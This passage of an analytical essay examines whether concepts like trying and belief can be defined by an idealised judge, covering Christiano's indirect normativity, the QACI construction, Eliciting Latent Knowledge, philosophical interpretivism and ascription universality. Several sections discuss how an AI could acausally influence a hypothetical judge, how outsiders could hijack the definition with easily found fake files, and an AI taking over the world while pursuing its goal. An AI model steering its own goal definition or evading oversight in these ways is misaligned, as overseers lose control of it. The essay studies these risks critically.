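The council needs only a yes or no answer for the June film, but the full proposal goes further. Its first question is how to score an AI's possible actions well, and the reply has to be in a formal language. A reply that isn't valid mathematics is discarded. The AI then looks for an action with a high score.

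### A small calculation

Suppose there are only two possible worlds, with the figures in the table.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mass with which the search finds the file | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight × mass | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Probability that Ana replies yes | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to yes | 0.210 | 0.008 |

The contributions to yes add up to 0.218. This isn't yet a probability, because yes and no together have a mass of only 0.34. If we normalise, which means dividing by the total so that the answers add up to 1, the probability of yes is

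0.218 / 0.34 ≈ 0.64.

If we ignore how well the search found the file and use only the prior weights, we get

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

If the council counts a film when the probability of a yes is above one half, the June film counts under the first method but not the second.

Leake and Persson keep the mass for finding the question, as in the first method. They don't do the same for the reply. Suppose the search finds any reply at all with a mass of only 0.1 in the first world, perhaps because the computer there saves messages in an awkward format, but with a mass of 0.9 in the second. If we kept these masses too, yes would get

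(0.30 × 0.07 + 0.04 × 0.18) / (0.30 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.9) ≈ 0.43.

They avoid this by normalising the replies separately for each place where the search finds the question, because once the definition has found the question, it should get the answer however hard the answer is to find. They don't normalise the final total. If they combine the scores by averaging, leaving the total unnormalised doesn't change which action an AI would choose as best, since it shrinks every action's score by the same factor.

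The first method resembles ordinary reasoning from evidence in that it raises the weight of the first world from 0.6 to 0.88, as Ben might if he learned something five times more likely there. But the 0.5 and the 0.1 aren't the probabilities of any evidence. They depend partly on the length of the search programs, and so on the language we write them in. Suppose another language makes the programs three bits longer in the first world, and each extra bit halves the mass. The 0.5 then becomes 0.0625, and the probability of yes falls from 0.64 to 0.44. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which describes an earlier version of the construction, lists this dependence among the ways that version could fail. Details of how the programs are encoded might determine most of the result.

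We now have 0.64, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.44, although in all four cases Ana would say yes with probability 0.7 in one world and 0.2 in the other. The differences come from the choice of prior, programming language and point at which to normalise, none of which Ana made and which she probably wouldn't understand. "Whatever Ana would say" therefore also depends on whoever made those choices. The council should publish them along with its count, and check whether other reasonable choices would move films near the threshold to the other side of it.

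### Is the model the person?

The simplest program that fits a person's records may be a model of the whole universe rather than of the person. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) discusses the possibility that the universe has a short description. Ana's brain was shaped by a lifetime of chance events, so a program that describes the laws of physics and then specifies where she is might be shorter than any program that describes her brain directly. It would fit her records perfectly. But Christiano's construction has to take the model out of its surroundings and connect it to T, and it isn't clear how to do that with a model of the universe.

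Another worry is that a mind is fragile, so a model with a small mistake might behave nothing like the person. Christiano argues in *What is paul-boxing?* that this makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model will soon make a bad prediction, and the records will rule it out. This is a good reply if the mistake shows up in the records. But if all Ana's January films showed robots on wheels, two models could agree about every one of them and disagree about a robot with legs. The records wouldn't determine which model is Ana, and the definition needs the right model precisely for the films that aren't in the records.

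Leake and Persson don't have this problem in the same form, because they start with a model of the whole world and only need to find a file in it. But their search can find the wrong file. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* warns that intelligent beings elsewhere, including in the future, could take control of the definition by setting up question-answering processes that are very easy to find.

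Suppose the real world has a prior weight of 0.99, but its file is hard to find and gets a mass of 0.001. A fake world has a weight of 0.01, and somebody there has made an easily found copy of the file, with a mass of 0.5. Multiplying weight by mass gives 0.00099 for the real world and 0.005 for the fake one, so after normalising, the fake world has about 83% of the influence on the answer. If we ignored the masses, it would have 1%, but we would also give full weight to worlds in which the search barely finds Ana's file, so neither method is safe.

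The suggested remedy is to favour files that could have causally affected the AI. The later version does something like this by requiring each world to contain two other large records in the right places, one from before the question and one from after it but before anyone starts the AI. It also gives priority to the matching states closest in time. Whoever made the fake would have to copy all of this, which would make faking harder, but nobody has shown that it would be hard enough.

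### Would her answers still carry authority?

Even a perfect model of Ana might give bad answers in a setting nobody has ever been in. A reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* compared Christiano's proposal to kidnapping someone and confining him to a box for the rest of his life to work on one moral question. After ten years, the reader said, he might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would first make herself comfortable and find some company.

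That creates new problems. Her early decisions about her surroundings could change her character unpredictably. She might enjoy herself so much that she never started on the question. If she wanted colleagues, she would have to create and organise them, and keep everyone's values from drifting, including her own. One reader thought this was far too hard for one person. She could look for people like us by simulating every possible history of Earth, but some of those worlds would be horrifying, and a decent person would refuse to create them. Another reader worried that she might decide selfishness was right and tell the AI to look after her instead of us.

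Christiano added his own objection that anyone who finds herself with an infinitely powerful computer will soon realise she is hypothetical, which might change her view of how much hypothetical people matter.

Leake and Persson's setting is much more ordinary, just one day in front of a normal computer. But the real file contained random text, so if Ana opens it and finds a clear question about a robot, she can work out that this isn't what really happened. As with the chameleon, the test may change what it is supposed to reveal.

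The setting may not matter much in the end if people who think for long enough all reach the same conclusions, whether or not they were hungry or had colleagues. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes this as possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. The assumption seems safer for questions about robots than for ethical ones, because anyone with enough time can test an answer about a robot, for example by trying the empty drain.

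A definer who needs a judge much better than any real one also has to imagine a stranger setting. For the June film, the council can imagine Ana on an ordinary morning with the log in front of her. We know roughly what she is like on such mornings, and could make her reasons part of the answer. Suppose the council instead imagines her after a thousand years of thinking about agency, and she says that no robot ever tries to do anything. She may have discovered something, or she may have come to use "trying" in a sense nobody else uses. We can't argue with her to find out, so it is hard to see why we should accept her answer over our own.

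### Answers that nobody can compute

No program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every piece of data, so nobody can carry out either construction exactly. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges this and expresses the hope that an AI could approximate the answer with something like logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The post describes it as encouraging that a human can already make some helpful guesses about what the process would choose.

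The comparison with primes makes this sound easier than it is. Nobody can count the primes below 2^(2^100), but we know from a theorem that about one number in 9 × 10²⁹ near that size is prime. We have no such theorem about Ana, so we base our guesses about what she would say on having met her or people like her, not on the definition.

One reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* objected that an AI may not be able to reason about such a definition even if we can. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from some data, from which it is practically impossible to recover the data. Suppose we give the AI only a hash of the person's brain scans, and define H by a search through all possible scans for the ones with that hash. The definition still refers to the same person, and we can still predict that she would condemn torture, because we know where the hash came from. But the AI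 can't predict this from the formal definition alone unless it can break the hash.

Christiano answered that the AI could use people's understanding of each other, or ask them. The reader replied that the AI would need a usable model of people before it could draw on their understanding, and that it wasn't clear what it could ask, since nobody knows how to define torture formally. The first objection is less serious now, because AI systems trained on human writing can predict quite well what people would say about torture. They would still have to recognise that the formal definition was about people.

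The AI might also use up the world's resources working out its goal, before it learns that H would have objected. Another reader thought that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would serve its goal would probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That seems plausible, but it requires a lot of insight from a system that hasn't yet worked out what its goal is.

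An uncomputable definition can still be precise, but it isn't an operational definition in Bridgman's sense, because nobody can perform the operation. The council would have to publish somebody's estimate of the calculation's result. Ben's predictions of Ana's reports were also estimates, but he could eventually check them against her answer sheet.

### Influence on a judge who doesn't exist

The charming engineer can't influence a hypothetical Ana by taking her to lunch. But suppose that while thinking about the film, she works out that his company will give a holiday to every judge who says yes. He has then influenced her without meeting her. If she can predict him well enough, his policy matters rather than anything he does to her.

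An AI could influence Christiano's hypothetical person in the same way. She has an unlimited computer, so she can simulate the AI and see how it would respond to each answer she might give. The AI then has a reason to be the kind of system that responds well when she makes its goal easy to achieve. This is sometimes called acausal influence, because no signal passes from the AI to her. One reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* thought this possibility was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

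Another reader replied that she shouldn't listen to the AI: the hypothetical process should take no input from it, never simulate it, and output its result blindly. This would probably work, but it makes her answer less useful. Christiano wanted the people in the simulation to watch the AI's reasoning and reward it accordingly, which they can't do without looking at it. He replied that they would look at the AI once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. But they would have to judge for themselves when they were powerful enough, and a mistake could give the AI control of its own goal.

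Leake and Persson's Ana replies before anyone has started the AI, so the AI can't send her messages or bribe her. She can still speculate about it, but with only a day and an ordinary computer she can't predict it in much detail, which gives her some protection that Christiano's unlimited thinker lacks.

### Why Christiano changed his definition

Christiano later gave up most of the 2012 construction. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he said that other methods had mostly replaced the model built from records, and that the box had never really been necessary. He also advised against specifying values directly through a definition of a human mind. He preferred instructions such as "do whatever it is that people want", which an AI could often follow by asking people.

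He and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a new definition in their 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. ARC describes the report's main problem as translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Suppose an AI knows that the robot's sensor was off, but Ana has only seen the film. If we train the AI to answer questions as people would, it may learn to predict that Ana would say yes, instead of telling us that the sensor was off.

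The new definition assumes that researchers have solved this problem, at least for questions that people can understand. A person then judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours and chooses somebody to make the later decisions. By default she chooses herself a day later. That person does the same, and so on. The people at the end of a long chain may be wise enough to judge the distant future, which the first person couldn't do.

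Christiano made the change partly because it wasn't clear that an AI able to gain power could also reason about the abstract mathematics of the 2012 definition. The new definition requires fairly easy predictions about people, and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI should be able to make anyway. He was also concerned, though less so, that the 2012 definition relied on people who were very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions. The people in the new definition's chain live in the real world, with an AI to protect them. Ideally, none of them would have reason to suspect that she was a hypothetical person in a definition.

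The chain might lead to people in very unlikely futures. The AI could predict little about them, because it never needed to know about them to gain power. Christiano hoped to avoid this by choosing people very similar to those who will really exist.

Christiano was less sure what to do about people who come to regret their own past. The AI considers many possible futures and is meant to reject any in which people would say that things had gone wrong. But suppose one of those people realises that her world went wrong years ago. If she says so, the AI will choose a different future and she will never exist, so she has a strong reason to say everything is fine. Christiano thought this probably ruled out the strongest form of the proposal, and he didn't know how to deal with it.

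The council could respond to the change more simply by waiting for the film to arrive and asking Ana in June, instead of working out what she would have said in January. It would then have to work to keep the engineer away from her for five months.

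## Can having a belief consist in what an interpreter would say?

Whether the council asks Ana in January or in June, her answer tells it what she believes about a robot. So far we have taken it for granted that she believes things. But belief is at least as hard to define as trying, and some philosophers explain it by a judge's verdict too. Interpretivists hold that what someone believes and wants is exactly what a well-informed interpreter would say he believes and wants. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, gives the claim about belief roughly this form:

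x believes that p if and only if an appropriately informed Ideal Interpreter, supposing there were one, would tend to attribute that belief to x.

Here p can be any claim, such as that there is a dog on the pavement. The Ideal Interpreter is an imaginary person, like us but much better at working out what people think. Interpretivists, as Byrne understands them, hold that we can know this equivalence just by reflecting on the concept of belief, which makes it a case of Wright's Basic Equation. Byrne finds the view in the work of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, and argues that it is false.

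The interpreter can't start out knowing what x believes, because that would make the equivalence empty, but she can know a lot about what is inside x. Suppose x is a hollow shell controlled by a computer on Mars, which uses a vast list of what a normal person would do in every situation. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke thinks the shell has no beliefs. If he is right, we can tell the interpreter about the computer. There would be a bigger problem if she had to know that the Martians who run it are thinking beings, since they might be puppets of the Venusians, and the Venusians puppets of somebody else. Byrne replies that the Martians are irrelevant, because it shouldn't matter if the computer were brain-sized and sat in the shell's head. That seems right for the shell, but it doesn't help with a remote-controlled delivery robot. There we want to know whether the aims are the robot's or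 the driver's, so the interpreter also has to find out about the driver's mind.

### Dennett's interpreter and Davidson's

Dennett describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can work from its physical make-up or from its design, but the machine is too complicated for either to be much use in practice. Or we can take the "intentional stance" and treat it as an opponent who wants to win and thinks it should get its queen out early. In 1979 he claimed that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in a way we can reliably predict by the intentional stance. On this view, something believes that p if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief.

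Dennett's interpreter therefore uses the same methods as everyone else, only better. Byrne calls her the Homely Interpreter. She never loses concentration and makes no mistakes about non-mental facts. She may know anything that ordinary people would treat as evidence, such as whether the subject's ears went red, as long as it isn't itself a fact about his mind. She has to see him, but she can do so by watching footage from hidden cameras that film him from every angle. We couldn't tell whether a painting was beautiful from a list of its colour patches, and Byrne thinks a list of movements would be just as little use to someone relying on everyday methods.

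Davidson's interpreter is more like a scientist who has just arrived in an unknown country. This Radical Interpreter knows neither what the subject believes nor what his words mean. Her evidence includes the fact that he says "es regnet" when it is raining. Davidson also lets her know which sentences the subject holds true before she knows what they mean. Byrne finds this odd, because holding a sentence true is already a state of mind, but he allows it for the sake of argument. He also allows that somebody could write down all her evidence, so that she could interpret the subject from a laboratory without ever meeting him.

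### When the verdict is itself a belief

Suppose Ben believes that the robot is broken. On the interpretivist's account, he has this belief if and only if the interpreter would attribute it to him. But to attribute a belief to Ben is to believe that he has it, so the account explains Ben's belief in terms of the interpreter's belief. The same problem arose earlier for "agent", though not for "red".

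The interpretivist's account fails if she means it as a reduction, that is, as an explanation of belief in terms of something else. Ben's belief would consist in the interpreter's belief about Ben. Hers would consist in what a second interpreter would believe about her, and so on, and we would never reach anything that wasn't a belief. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) quote a similar objection from Paul Boghossian, who argued that judgements can't in general determine what people's thoughts are about, because the judgements must already be about something.

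Having the interpreter tick a card, as Ana does, probably wouldn't stop the regress, even though a tick isn't a belief. A tick attributes a belief to Ben only if it means that he has one, and its meaning presumably depends on what the interpreter believes and intends. If we count ticks regardless of their meaning, we avoid the circle but lose any reason to expect that they will match beliefs.

Byrne therefore treats interpretivism as only an equivalence, with neither side more basic than the other, which avoids the regress. An equivalence can still be informative, just as we learn something when we find out that Ana and Ben are the same height, even if we don't know how tall either is. If this equivalence holds, nobody has beliefs that an ideal interpreter couldn't discover. It would also explain why two physically identical people in identical surroundings must believe the same things. The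 interpreter would have no grounds for treating them differently, and her verdicts always match the facts. We could accept the equivalence without identifying beliefs with brain states, but we would no longer be saying what having a belief consists in.

### Beliefs that an interpreter would miss

Byrne argues that even the equivalence is false. Some of his counterexamples work only against the Homely Interpreter. One believer gives off rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near him. We could ask what the interpreter would say if the rays stopped, but his beliefs might produce the rays by a law of nature, so that without the rays he would believe different things. Another believer is invisible, or so large that nobody can see more than a small part of him. A third has extraordinary senses and believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is interpreting him. If an interpreter starts to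 watch, he notices and drops the belief, so she can never discover it.

The third believer is like Dora, and Wright's provisional equation handles him the same way, but again it doesn't cover people who are alone. It doesn't help with the rays either, because the interpreter would be present and still get things wrong.

These cases are far-fetched, but one possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim that should be knowable by reflection alone. The case of the rays is the least convincing, because the Homely Interpreter can watch films at home, out of range. Byrne would have to add that the rays spoil the films too. Davidson's interpreter avoids all these problems if she can work from a written record.

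Byrne's next case is much more ordinary, and it applies to both interpreters. You are walking alone in a forest and glimpse a rabbit in the long grass. You think "a rabbit", but you give no sign of it, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten the rabbit. For a moment you certainly believed that there was a rabbit ahead. But an interpreter who knew only how you behaved would at best be undecided, and she might conclude that you saw nothing, especially if you later say so sincerely. Looking inside your head might not help, because even if a light marked "rabbit" came on in your brain, she couldn't work out what it showed by reflecting on the concept of belief.

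The belief could still have affected what you did. If you dislike rabbits and had met a rabbit hunter round the next bend, you would have told him where to look. So the interpreter needs to know what you would have done as well as what you did. Byrne points out that we can't describe this to her in terms of what you would have believed, since we are trying to explain belief. If we instead gave her an enormous list of movements you would have made, she would be nothing like an ordinary person taking the intentional stance, or an anthropologist in a strange country. Byrne couldn't find a clear argument for interpretivism in either philosopher's work, and he thinks any argument that starts from what such people do must fail.

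This objection is stronger against the arguments for interpretivism than against interpretivism itself, which could be true even if nobody had argued for it well. The Homely Interpreter may also be able to get the missing facts by ordinary methods, since Byrne allows her to study an exact duplicate of the subject in duplicate surroundings. If she had a thousand duplicates of you at the moment you saw the rabbit, she could send a hunter to meet one and ask another what was in the grass. She would still have to tell which tests reveal a belief the duplicate already had and which create one, because a duplicate who hears the question may look again.

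Byrne also considers a weaker claim, on which the interpreter may miss some beliefs but never attributes one wrongly. Suppose a man looks at a cup, says that there is a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He surely believes that the cup is there, but he would behave the same way if he thought it was a clever illusion and was hiding this. To rule this out, the interpreter again has to know what he would have done in other circumstances. If she knows only what he did and must never be wrong, she will attribute hardly any beliefs.

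The weakest version is only that x thinks if the interpreter would judge that x thinks. Byrne connects this with the Turing test, which he considers needlessly hard because the machine must pass for a human being, not just for something that thinks. He doubts anyone could find a convincing counterexample to this version. But he suspects it appeals to people for a bad reason, namely that the people we know are such clear examples of other minds that there must be other minds.

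### Learning the subject's language

People express many of their beliefs only in words, so the interpreter has to understand their language. We can't just give her this knowledge, because it would include facts about what the subject believes. Byrne doubts that an idealised version of himself, moved to China, would have to be able to learn Chinese by everyday methods. People who move to China do learn Chinese, and someone with a perfect memory would probably learn it quickly, but this is a fact about human beings. We couldn't work out just by thinking about belief that it holds for every possible speaker and language.

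Davidson held that meaning is essentially public, and Byrne reconstructs an argument from this. Other people can always come to know what a speaker's words mean. Their reasons for thinking they understand him come from observing behaviour. It should therefore be possible to learn any language by observing somebody who speaks it.

Byrne raises several objections to this argument. If "behaviour" means bare movements and sounds, it is doubtful that we observe only behaviour, because we also see people state things and ask for things. The conclusion doesn't follow anyway, since people might all know a language that nobody could learn, for example if they were born knowing it. The conclusion is also too weak to support Davidson's view. If a man hardly ever speaks, we might be able to learn his language only from his neighbours, but the Radical Interpreter has to find out what he believes by studying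 the man himself.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object to the idea that what a person believes could depend on what an interpreter can say about them. A child may learn its first language with the help of innate knowledge, and a linguist in the field already knows a lot about people and other languages. Their success doesn't show that somebody with only the Radical Interpreter's evidence would succeed. If that interpreter failed, we would naturally conclude that she had too little evidence, not that the speaker had no beliefs.

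Davidson replied in 1994 that he had claimed only that radical interpretation is possible, not that it must be possible for every language. Byrne takes this to mean that human languages happen to allow it. That may well be true, but it concedes most of the objection. It also fits badly with one of Davidson's arguments against scepticism, in which an interpreter who knew everything about the world would find most of our beliefs true, so most of them must be true. If she could interpret us only because human languages happen to allow it, we can't use this argument against a sceptic until we have shown him that we know they do.

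### The subject as her own interpreter

Crispin Wright gives a first-person account of intentions, in which the person who has the intention is also the judge. Suppose Jones intends to go to Montreal tomorrow. He usually knows this at once, as he knows that he has a headache. But there is no special feeling of intending to go to Montreal, and even if there were, it couldn't determine which of his actions tomorrow would carry out the intention. Like honesty, an intention is also closely connected with what the person goes on to do. Wright suggests that Jones's judgement about what he intends helps to determine what he intends, rather than detecting it.

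Wright first considers an equation on which Jones intends to go if and only if he believes that he intends to, provided that he is attentive, understands the concept of intention and isn't deceiving himself. The last condition comes close to requiring that he be right about his intentions, so Wright drops it. Without it, the equation is false as a general claim, because some people do deceive themselves. But Wright thinks we are entitled to accept it for any particular person unless we learn something that counts against it. He explains this entitlement by saying that people's judgements about their intentions partly determine what those intentions are.

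According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright's general account is that a person knows facts of this kind because she knows her own judgements directly. For intentions, this seems only to shift the difficulty to judgements. Jones knows what he intends because he knows what he judges, but judging is a state of mind too. If a further judgement fixed what he judges, we would be back in the regress.

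Richard Holton argued in 1993 that Jones may still be detecting his intention even if Wright's equation is true. Perhaps "intention" means whatever inner state plays a certain role, and part of that role is to make people believe that they have it. We would then know by reflection that people's judgements about their intentions are mostly right. But the intention would cause the judgement, as a low tank causes a fuel light to come on. This is a serious problem for Wright because it explains the presumption in Jones's favour without his judgement determining what he intends.

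Self-deception makes the problem worse. Suppose Jones sincerely says every January that he intends to stop smoking, and then buys cigarettes for the whole month. Wright accepts that a large enough conflict between what people say and what they do can show that they are wrong about their intentions. But then Jones's conduct matters as well as his judgement, and his wife may judge that conduct better than he does. Animals are also a problem for Wright, because a cat waiting at a mouse hole seems to intend to catch the mouse but presumably has no opinion about its intentions.

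### Ascriptions that need no revision

Mölder (2018), in *Mind Re-ascribed*, defends a third-person account without an ideal interpreter. On his "ascription theory", people have exactly the mental states that are "canonically ascribable" to them. Jackman (2017), in *Interpretivism and “Canonical” Ascriptions*, explains that an ascription is canonical if it fits the evidence nearly as well as possible and wouldn't need revision once made. The evidence consists of the subject's behaviour, history and language, the things around him that affect him, and the other mental states that we can ascribe to him.

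Mölder drops the ideal interpreter because real people can't do what she does. He argues that if hers were the only canonical ascriptions of belief, ours would never meet the standard, even when we ascribed beliefs to ourselves. Jackman replies that an ordinary ascription could still be correct if it agreed with hers, just as a schoolboy's answer can be right although he isn't a great mathematician. Mölder thinks such agreement would be luck. That seems too pessimistic, since an interpreter who knew more than we do would often have no reason to disagree with us about whether a man wants his lunch. Jackman offers what looks like a better reason for dropping her, which is that there may be no complete set of rules for deciding which interpretation fits the evidence best. In that case, nothing determines what she would say. Mölder welcomes this as an additional argument.

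Since the evidence for one belief includes other beliefs, Mölder doesn't reduce belief to anything else. He separates what a belief is from what it takes to have one. Similarly, we can know what a house is without knowing what the law requires for someone to own one. He answers only the second question, and he assumes that words already have meanings. He acknowledges that his account would be circular if meaning depended on mental states.

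It is less clear what decides whether an ascription "requires revision". If the evidence alone decides, no interpreter is needed, and Byrne says that an account that could do without the interpreter isn't interpretivism at all. If the answer depends on what people would accept, the account uses those people's beliefs to explain what belief is.

Mölder cites experiments in which people readily ascribe beliefs to groups, robots and ghosts, none of which have biological brains. He concludes that if these ascriptions need no revision, a brain isn't necessary for having beliefs. For him, what has beliefs depends on how people ascribe them, though a critic would say that the experiments show only how people talk. On Mölder's view, if people kept saying that a delivery robot believed there was a dog ahead, and nothing in the available evidence gave them reason to take it back, the robot would believe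 it.

### The priest and the deacon

Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that two people can contradict each other about what a third person believes and both be right. A woman goes to Mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection. Her priest thinks that taking part in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief, and concludes that she does. They agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The table shows how, on Curry's reading, different interpretivists would treat their disagreement.

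| Interpretivist | What makes an ascription right | The priest and the deacon |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | It makes her most intelligible as a rational person | At least one of them is wrong |
| Dennett | It does best at predicting her behaviour | One is wrong, unless they predict equally well in the long run |
| Mölder | It fits the evidence and the normal practice of the community | They have a reason to revise further |
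| Curry | She fits the ascriber's own model of someone with that belief | Both can be right |

Curry cites evidence that people's models of belief vary. Cultures with few words for mental states seem to have coarser models, and people have more detailed models of members of their own group. People also ascribe beliefs for many purposes, including predicting others, judging them and controlling what they do. Davidson could accept this evidence that people interpret each other differently and still say that some of them are wrong. Curry answers that a rule about how we ought to interpret people doesn't determine which models we actually use, and that our beliefs exist in relation to those models. He draws a comparison with colour vision. A raspberry may look dull red to him and much brighter to a bear. The bear's way of seeing is better for finding raspberries, but neither is making a mistake.

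The woman's own opinion doesn't settle the matter either. On Curry's view, she believes one thing in relation to the priest, another in relation to the deacon and perhaps something else in relation to herself. If the deacon adopts the priest's model, he will be right to say that she believes in the resurrection. He was also right last week when he said that she didn't, even though she hasn't changed.

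This has the same drawback as giving Ana and Ben separate concepts of trying, because the priest and the deacon no longer contradict each other. Curry can say that they still disagree about which model to use, which matters because they would counsel the woman differently. That is plausible here, since they already agree about all her thoughts and habits. People argue the same way about whether a man of 179 centimetres is tall. But if the deacon expects her to stop coming to Mass and the priest doesn't, one of them will be wrong about her, whichever model he uses. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states can also explain the original case differently, for example by saying that the woman has a credence of 0.55 in the resurrection.

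Curry thinks that believing something is being disposed to act, think and feel in a pattern that fits somebody's model. Krzysztof Poslajko objects that Curry could keep the dispositions and leave out the interpreters. An interpretivist has to say whether beliefs could exist without interpreters, and why we should think interpretation plays any part in making beliefs what they are. Poslajko thinks a theory with only the dispositions is simpler and avoids these questions.

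Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, answers that beliefs could not exist without interpreters. The woman kneels, recites the creed and perhaps feels hopeful at funerals, and something has to make these dispositions parts of one belief. If a single state of her brain does it, the belief is that state. Otherwise, he argues, only people's models can group them. He compares this to a peach, which is nutritious only because there are animals that can digest it, although its chemistry would be the same without them.

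Curry's argument depends on there being no other way to group the dispositions, but he says only that he hasn't found one. Poslajko could reply that our models pick out a pattern that was already there, just as people picked out Orion without putting its stars in the sky. Curry agrees that the patterns are real, but says it takes a model to make one of them a belief.

Curry may be able to handle the circle more easily than Byrne's interpretivists can. He distinguishes the beliefs that people ascribe to each other in daily life from the inner states that psychologists use to explain how minds work. The priest's model of belief could be one of these inner states, so that he could have it even if nobody ascribed any beliefs to him. Curry would then have to explain how an inner state comes to be a model of belief without mentioning anyone's ascriptions.

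Fodor and Lepore's objection still applies to Curry's view. In a world where nothing ever interprets anything, a wolf might wait outside a burrow because a rabbit has just run into it. On Curry's view, the wolf would have all the dispositions of an ordinary wolf but wouldn't believe that the rabbit is inside. Curry could reply that a peach wouldn't be nutritious either if nothing in that world could digest it. That is easier to accept, because whether a peach is nutritious obviously depends on what it does for whoever eats it, whereas the wolf seems able to expect a rabbit without anyone else.

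## Can a judge's expectations define what a program believes or aims at?

Interpretivists mostly describe their interpreter in words, so it is often hard to say what she would conclude about a wolf or a delivery robot. Some AI researchers have replaced her with a probability distribution. They can then calculate whether a program is well informed, or has an aim, from an observer's probabilities and what the program does.

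Their reasons are partly practical. If Ana has to supervise a program too complicated for her to follow, she will want to be sure it doesn't know anything important that she doesn't.

### What a computation believes

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) imagines a question-answering system, A, that must be better informed than some computation, C. A could be a large team of people, or an AI debate with a human judge. If C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that would work, A should know about the backdoor. Christiano calls A "ascription universal" if it is better informed than every C. No fixed system could meet this standard, so he lets A's resources grow with the complexity of C.

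We can easily find out what A believes by asking it. If it answers that there are "probably" infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, we ascribe that belief to it. This wouldn't work for somebody who spoke only Spanish or who lied, but Christiano doesn't need a method that works for everyone.

C may not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows several other methods. If C plays chess, we can assume it is trying to win and ask what it would have to believe for its moves to make sense. Or if C outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number hadn't been prime, we can say that C knows the number is prime. Christiano isn't sure this can be made precise, since 113,327 could not have failed to be prime.

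Different methods can ascribe different beliefs to the same program. We could also read the chess program as trying to play like a human, and it would then have beliefs about people. Christiano requires A to be better informed than C according to every "reasonable" method, and admits that this word is the biggest source of informality in his definition. His rule of thumb is that the method shouldn't do the difficult computation itself. If we needed a chess engine to translate a thermostat's clicks into good moves, the knowledge of chess would be in the engine. But if a program simulates a room atom by atom, and Alice and Bob are in the room, it is debatable whether the program has beliefs about Alice and Bob or only about atoms.

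One reader objected that this prescribes beliefs instead of ascribing them, because the outputs of an imperfectly rational system don't determine what it believes. Christiano told another reader that he wasn't assuming any fact about what a system believes, so we may even say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what pleases God. This doesn't make A's task harder, because beliefs we assign arbitrarily contain no information. C is hard to match only if it does work that makes its beliefs accurate. This answer is good enough for supervising C, but it means we can't use his definition to find out what C believes.

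### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Christiano then has to define "better informed". Learning a true fact can make someone less accurate about something else, so the definition can't require greater accuracy about everything. For example, when Ana learns that a dog was lying on the pavement, she may become more confident that the robot was avoiding it, although the robot was following a stored route.

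He therefore defines the comparison from a judge's point of view. Let E stand for the judge's expectations, E₁ for A's, and E₂ for those that some method ascribes to C. E₁ dominates E₂ from the judge's standpoint if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. X is the thing they are estimating. If X is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, its expectation is just the probability of the claim. Φ is a piece of information about the two sets of expectations. "Nice" means roughly that it is simple to state and that we could confirm it by checking finitely many of the numbers to limited precision. The left side is the judge's own estimate of X once she has this information, and the right side is what she then expects A's estimate to be.

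Suppose X is 1 if there is a dog behind a parked van and 0 otherwise, and Ana can't see behind the van. A gives a probability of 0.2 that the dog is there, and the beliefs we ascribe to the robot's program give 0.9. Φ is the approximate values of both probabilities. The right side of the equation is then about 0.2, so for the equation to hold, Ana must also estimate about 0.2 given Φ, ignoring the 0.9. If she would estimate 0.5 instead, she thinks the program's beliefs reflect information that A lacks, so A doesn't dominate the program.

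It isn't enough for Ana to trust A on average. Suppose that when A's figure is 0.2, she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the program's figure is 0.9. She would put the probability of a dog at 0.5 in those cases and at 1/6 in the others. Her overall estimate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.2, so she accepts A's figure until she hears the program's.

Dominance also depends on how a system arrived at its figures. Two systems may give the same figures, one by careful calculation and the other because somebody typed in a lucky guess, and Ana may trust only the calculation.

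None of this guarantees that A is better informed. If Ana wrongly believes the robot's camera is broken, A may dominate the program in her view even though the program detects every dog. Christiano thinks a subjective guarantee is good enough, because people worry about AI safety when they expect something bad to happen, and the guarantee would remove that expectation. The guarantee is fairly demanding, since it has to hold whatever Ana could learn about the two sets of beliefs, but it can't correct her mistake about the camera.

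The result also changes with the judge. If Ana has already seen the dog, her estimate is 1 whatever A outputs, so A's 0.2 no longer satisfies the equation. A's estimates have to reflect everything the judge knows. One reader pointed out that this would include a random number the judge had just thought of. Christiano acknowledges that a debate he judges may be universal from his standpoint, but one judged by Alice isn't unless he thinks she knows everything he does.

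We could avoid this by using the standpoint of somebody who knows less, but another reader asked why we should trust that standpoint over our own. Christiano replied that you should be fairly happy with an AI that you would expect to be safe if you knew no chemistry. He acknowledged that such an AI might still cause a disaster that a chemist would foresee, so his reply offers a chemist little reassurance. He considered the dependence on a standpoint a flaw in his approach, and hoped somebody would replace it with an account of justified belief.

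### Measuring aims in bits

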